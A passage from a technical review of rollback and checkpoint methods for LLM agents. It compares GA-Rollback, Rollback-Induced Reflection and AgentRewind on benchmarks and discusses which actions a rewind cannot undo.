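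They saved a snapshot of each of the 24 states, restored it five times, and compared the copies' hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the saved data. For every state, the five copies had identical hashes and behaved identically. But the copies often behaved differently from the live run, the original process that continued without interruption.

| Continuation compared with the live run | States that differed, 5% failure rate | States that differed, 20% failure rate |
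|---|---|---|
| New run from the start with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot and position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshot left out one item, the environment's position in the stream of random numbers that generated tool failures. The live run had already used some of those numbers, but each restored copy started again from the beginning of the stream. The copies therefore matched one another but differed from the live run about as often as unrelated random numbers would. Saving the position in the stream removed every difference.

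The final grade never differed in any condition, because the script repeated failed calls until they worked. A few extra failures only added time. A check based only on grades would therefore have missed the problem. A language model might respond to a failed call by trying another tool or giving up, and the experiment didn't measure how often that would change the outcome.

To estimate a success probability, the restored runs need the right distribution of tool failures, but not the same failures as the live run. If five continuations all start at the same place in the stream, they get the same sequence of tool failures, so they provide less independent evidence than five separate draws. But to find out what would have happened in one particular run, the failures must match exactly.

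The model's output is often harder to reproduce than the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with the same seed on a service run by another company, and the text differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. For hosted models, comparing success rates over many runs may be the only realistic option.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour:

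- The study should change the suspected cause at a restored state and run the agent from there. Otherwise, it should use a method that earlier tests of this kind have validated, and report its uncertainty.
- It should include runs restored with an unedited history and report how closely they match the live run.
- A claim about one particular run requires exact replay. A claim about success rates requires repeated runs that agree with the live system within a margin chosen in advance.
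- The researchers should show that their check would detect a faulty restoration.

They found that none of the re-running methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow, DoVer and REFLECT, reported a measured rate of agreement suited to its claims. ReplayRCA, which their review doesn't cover, meets more of the standard because its environment has no random events, its software verifies every tool result up to the chosen step, and it also re-runs the original action for comparison. Most deployed agents work with websites, databases and other people's software, where a researcher can't repeat every earlier step and check that nothing has changed.

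## Trials of rollback in agents

After an agent fails, the software that runs it can return it to a restore point, start it over or give up. In the address example, as calculated earlier, an agent that retries until it succeeds needs the fewest steps if it returns to just before step 2. It averages 5.9 steps per success that way, compared with 7.1 if it starts over.

### When a rewind is worth it

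The best restore point can change with the number of steps available. If there is time for only one attempt, starting over is slightly better, with a 70% chance of success compared with 68% from before step 2. Eight steps allow either one fresh start or two attempts from before step 2, which together have a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten steps allow two fresh starts, which raise that chance to 91%.

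These figures assume that the software restores the database as well as the text, that the attempts are independent, and that a check can distinguish success from failure. Attempts are not independent under greedy decoding. The calculation also fails if $V$ is an average over different tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 68% of tasks and never on the rest has an average $V$ of 0.68, but retrying doesn't help it.

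When an agent restarts from a poor restore point, more of the results that an unreliable check accepts are wrong. If the check wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts, about 96% of accepted results are correct when the agent restarts from before step 2, but only 74% when it restarts from before step 4.

The software also has to avoid disrupting runs that would have succeeded. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a critic interrupted a small model, Qwen-3-8B, as it answered factual questions. In one set of runs, the interruptions corrected 7 answers and spoiled 11 that would have been right. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent immediately answered "Gweilo" if left uninterrupted, but after three interruptions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling.

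Restarting is risky for the same reason. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. Restarting each failed run up to three times repaired 37 of them, or 6.9%. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. At these rates, restarting every run once, without checking which had failed, would repair about 13 failures and lose about 28 successes.

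### A second model that reviews the agent

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced GA-Rollback, in which an assistant model reviews the agent's actions. If the assistant finds a mistake, it identifies the earliest wrong action and explains the problem. The software then resets the environment, repeats the actions before that point, and lets the agent continue with the explanation in its prompt. The software ignores explanations that the assistant wrote with low confidence, and allows at most six rollbacks per task.

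The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-14B. In Game of 24, the agent must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, and WebShop simulates an online shop. Reflexion is an older method in which the agent writes a reflection on its failed attempt and starts over with that reflection in hand. Here it gets two attempts in total.

| Method | Game of 24 | ALFWorld | WebShop | Tokens per WebShop task |
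|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 5.4% | 78.3% | 34.0% | 5,400 |
| Reflexion | 18.8% | 91.8% | 39.6% | 7,200 |
| GA-Rollback | 17.2% | 89.6% | 41.2% | 34,100 |
| GA-Rollback with Reflexion | 23.6% | 92.6% | 45.2% | 49,700 |

GA-Rollback clearly improved on the agent alone, but starting over with a reflection did about as well. On WebShop, starting over used about a fifth as many tokens as GA-Rollback.

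None of the tests changed the restore point while keeping the feedback the same. The closest evidence comes from varying the size of the assistant. With an assistant of only 0.5 billion parameters, the agent solved 38.4% of the WebShop tasks, which is more than half of the way from 34.0% to 41.2%. A model that small probably can't locate errors well, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. On Game of 24, however, the agent solved only 6.8% with the small assistant, so having a capable assistant mattered much more there. Li and colleagues say that choosing the step to return to remains difficult on ALFWorld, where trajectories are longer.

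### Rollback-Induced Reflection

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, separate the decision to roll back from the choice of restore point and from the choice of what to remember. Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), works as follows:

1. Before every action, the software saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the state of its environment.
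2. A reviewer model inspects the run when the agent asks for a rollback, or after a set number of steps.
3. The reviewer decides whether the agent should continue. An action that failed because of something the agent can still put right, such as being in the wrong room, is not a reason to roll back. Repeating actions without learning anything new is.
4. If the reviewer chooses a rollback, a selector narrows the run down to an interval that probably contains the cause.
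5. The selector picks a checkpoint within that interval.
6. The model writes a note about the failed attempt. The software restores the checkpoint and adds the note to the agent's prompt.

The reviewer also gives a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for how urgently the run needs another review. The next scheduled review comes after roughly $4 + 4(1-\rho)$ steps, so the wait ranges from about four steps for a doubtful run to about eight for a promising one.

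For an interval from checkpoint $l$ to checkpoint $u$, the rule for the restore point is

$$r = \max\{\, i \in [l,u] : \text{checkpoint } i \text{ is free of the obstruction} \,\}.$$

This is the latest checkpoint that removes the problem, so it keeps as much valid work as possible. If the problem in the address example is that the agent has the wrong person, the rule selects the point just before step 2, the same point as the cost calculation. But the rule doesn't estimate $V$ or count the remaining steps, so it would also select that point in the earlier variant where reading the record takes 50 steps and a later restore point is better.

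The note records the goal, facts about the environment, results of earlier attempts, and the reasons for the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current position and the items it is carrying, because the rollback changes them. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a soap bottle in the toilet but put a spray bottle there. The software returned the agent to a point before it picked up the spray bottle. The note listed the contents of three cabinets, so the agent skipped the two it had already passed and found the soap bottle on the countertop.

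The table gives average success rates over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and GAIA. ScienceWorld simulates scientific experiments in text, and GAIA has questions that require web searches, files and code. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions and has no recovery method. Self-Refine adds criticism during the run, and LATS searches a tree of possible actions.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
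|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Self-Refine | 34.2% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| LATS | 37.6% | 53.3% | 67.3% |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

RIR had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion scored 52.6% and RIR 50.7%. Reflexion had an advantage there because the 24-step limit applied separately to each of its two attempts.

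GA-Rollback did worse than plain ReAct with both of the stronger models, so rollback can hurt an agent that would have done well without it. However, the test used another group's implementation of GA-Rollback.

### Changing only the restore point

Yu and colleagues also tested the choice of restore point on its own, which few other trials have done. They kept RIR's reviews and notes the same and changed only where the agent resumed. The results below cover 271 ScienceWorld tasks, and the last column is for Qwen3.8-27B.

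| Where the agent resumes | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is, with a note | 33.95% | 75.64% | 31.7 |
| At the start | 35.79% | 71.59% | 49.1 |
| At a checkpoint chosen in one stage | 36.16% | 71.96% | 38.6 |
| At a checkpoint chosen in two stages (RIR) | 36.67% | 79.70% | 39.2 |

With Qwen3.8-27B, the agent solved 21 more tasks with the two-stage choice of restore point than with the one-stage choice, and 22 more than when it started over. With the one-stage choice or when starting over, it solved fewer tasks than it did without rolling back. This is some of the best evidence so far that the choice of restore point itself affects the results, and that rolling back to a poor one can be worse than not rolling back.

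The evidence is limited. The paper describes its results as averages over three runs, but nearly every success rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 271. The average of three differing runs would be a whole number only about a third of the time, so the figures probably contain little more information than a single run. If the results are treated as independent samples, the differences of 21 and 22 tasks are about two standard errors, and RIR's lead of 11 tasks over the note alone is about one. The true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because all versions attempted the same tasks. With Qwen3-14B, all four versions are within three percentage points of one another.

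The study also does not test random checkpoints at the same distance from the failure. The two-stage selector may simply go back a different distance than the one-stage selector.

With Qwen3.8-27B, success fell to 74.17% when the method kept the rollback but left out the note. The complete method made 1.27 rollbacks and about 10.7 extra model calls per task, with the extra calls used for reviews, selection and notes. The version that only wrote notes made 9.7 extra calls, so most of these calls don't depend on rolling back.

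Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy with access to every checkpoint is at least as good as the best policy that can only restart, because the first can always choose to restart too. The result doesn't guarantee that a real selector will choose well.

### A good restore point with a bad note

A wrong note can keep a rollback from working, as happened in one failed ALFWorld run. The agent had to put a clean cloth on the countertop, but it first picked up a hand towel. It could hold only one object, so every later attempt to pick something up produced the message "Nothing happens". The reviewer wrongly concluded that the objects were the problem, and the notes eventually listed the cloth as something the agent couldn't pick up.

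Six of the nine rollbacks returned to a checkpoint at which the agent was already holding the towel. The selector was supposed to avoid checkpoints it had used before, but it once justified its choice by stating that a count of 1 was lower than 0. The fourth rollback went back far enough, to the start of the task, when the agent's hand was empty. The agent still had a note to avoid the cloth, and it picked up the towel again almost immediately. It ran out of steps after trying eight times to clean the towel.

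### What to erase and what to keep

Leaving a failed attempt in the context can cause further errors. As reported earlier, Sinha and colleagues found that models got worse at a simple task when their history contained wrong answers, although Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. But if the whole attempt is erased, the agent may repeat it.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities on 82 software engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. A run ended when the agent succeeded or when five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent decides when to rewind, chooses from up to 80 checkpoints, and writes a note that it keeps after rewinding. The results are for GPT-5.4.

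| What happens after a failed submission | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| The agent carries on | 62.2% |
| The agent starts over with notes | 78.0% |
| The agent can rewind files and context, and keeps a note | 87.8% |
| As above, but the failed attempt stays in the context | 65.9% |
| As above, but without the note | 51.2% |
| As above, but the files stay as they are | 43.9% |

The complete method did best by a wide margin. Rewinding without a note or without restoring the files did worse than never rewinding.

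Part of the drop to 65.9% may come from a mismatch between the files and the context, rather than from the agent being misled by its own errors. If the files are rolled back but the failed attempt stays in the context, the agent reads about changes that no longer exist. Rolling back only the context leaves changes in the files that the agent has no record of making.

The note might also matter less at a higher temperature, or if the agent still had the program's feedback after rewinding. The runs used a temperature of zero, so an agent that returned to an old prefix with nothing added would probably make the same choices again. Rewinding also erased the feedback, so without a note the agent had no record of which requirement it had failed.

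Other evidence supports restoring the files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents tried to repair a series of bugs in the same program. The agents repaired 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair with the program reset to a correct state, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

In one task, an agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical image files, then catalogue files that included six deliberately damaged ones. An agent that carried on after its mistakes repaired the library but overwrote the damaged files, and its replacements didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the files but discarded the repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. The rewinding agent also overwrote the files, but it returned to just before the catalogue step, which restored the files and kept the repairs. A note warned it about the setting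 that had caused the overwriting.

Zhuang and colleagues built the assignments themselves and included ordinary operations that are hard to undo, which favours a method that restores files. Rewinding had a much smaller advantage on the 89 tasks of an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. It completed 83.1% of them, four tasks more than carrying on, which completed 78.7%. Starting over completed 70.8%.

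The study didn't vary how the agent chose its checkpoint. The comparison between rewinding and starting over changes both the restore point and the notes. A script compiled the notes for a fresh start using the program's feedback, while the rewinding agent wrote its own.

### Separating the restore point from the advice

Luan and colleagues compared restore points, making a single attempt at each of their 536 failures. They replayed the recorded run up to a chosen event, such as a model response or a tool call, and let the agents continue from there.

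| Where the agents resume | Advice | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| At the last event | None | 1.3% |
| At a random event | None | 3.7% |
| At an event flagged as suspicious | Tailored to the suspected problem | 20.1% |
| At the start, up to three times | None | 6.9% |

Rolling back to the flagged event did 16 points better than rolling back to a random one, but only the flagged event came with advice. The difference therefore combines the effects of location and advice, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. Giving similar advice at random events would have separated the two effects.

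For many of these failures, rewinding could have saved little work anyway. Human annotators marked the earliest event at which an intervention seemed useful, and in 71% of the runs only two or three events came before it, so restarting from the beginning would have repeated little more than those events.

The exact restore point also matters less when the agent gets good advice. Suppose that in the address example, adding a note that the agent has the wrong person raises $V$ to 0.90 at both restore points, before step 2 and before step 3. Restarting before step 2 takes four steps per attempt, or 4.4 per success. Restarting before step 3 takes five steps per attempt, or 5.6 per success, because the agent has to return to the list and read a second record. Without the note, the averages were 5.9 and 12.0 steps per success. The note reduces the difference between the two restore points from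 about six steps to about one, so a trial that always includes a good note may show little benefit from choosing the better point.

Two other methods combine a diagnosis with advice in the same way. *AgentDebug* identifies the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the method as re-running the agent from the critical step. The feedback raised task success by a relative 26% across ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, which would turn a success rate of 40% into about 50%. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Re-running failed tasks with guidance about the root cause raised the recovery rate from 13.9% to 29.9%. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from finding the right step.

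### What a rewind cannot undo

Cutting back the text changes only what the model reads. Suppose the software rolls the address agent's context back to just before step 2 but doesn't restore the database. The agent may now pick the right person and update the right address, and a check of that customer's record will pass. The other customer's record still has the wrong address, and the agent's context no longer includes the mistake.

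AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's working folder, but it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. It also skips some items in the folder, including password files and the internal records of Git, the version-control system that stores a project's history. A rewind therefore wouldn't bring back a Git branch that the agent had deleted.

Yu and colleagues likewise point out that restoring a checkpoint can't retract an email. But the notes in their method describe earlier results as history, on the assumption that the rollback has undone them. An agent that reads such a note might therefore send the email again. Rollback software needs to keep a separate list of actions that still have effects and show it to the agent after every rewind.

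Some methods of restoring an earlier state can also repeat actions. GA-Rollback resets the environment and carries out the retained actions again. This is harmless in a simulated shop but could place a second order in a real one. AgentRewind avoids this problem by reading the earlier tool results from its log.

The best restore point can change when failures cause lasting harm. An agent that retries until it succeeds fails $(1-V)/V$ times on average before each success. In the address example, that is 0.43 failures from the start, 0.47 from before step 2 and 3.5 from before step 4. If each failure sends a customer a false confirmation, restarting from before step 4 sends more than seven times as many as restarting from before step 2. Restarting from the beginning sends slightly fewer than restarting from before step 2 but takes 1.3 more steps per success. It becomes the best choice once the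 harm from one false confirmation outweighs about 30 steps of work.

Running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, makes more of its actions reversible. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the system DeltaBox can restore the files and running programs in a sandbox. Its designers report that saving and restoring take milliseconds. Restoring running programs matters if, for example, the agent has started a database server that keeps recent changes in memory. However, the experiment with tool failures showed that even identical snapshots can omit something that affects the next step.

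A sandbox can restore a test copy of the customer database, but not the live database on another company's server. The software can hold outgoing messages and payments until the rest of the task passes its check. This works for a confirmation email, but not for a question the agent needs answered before it can continue.
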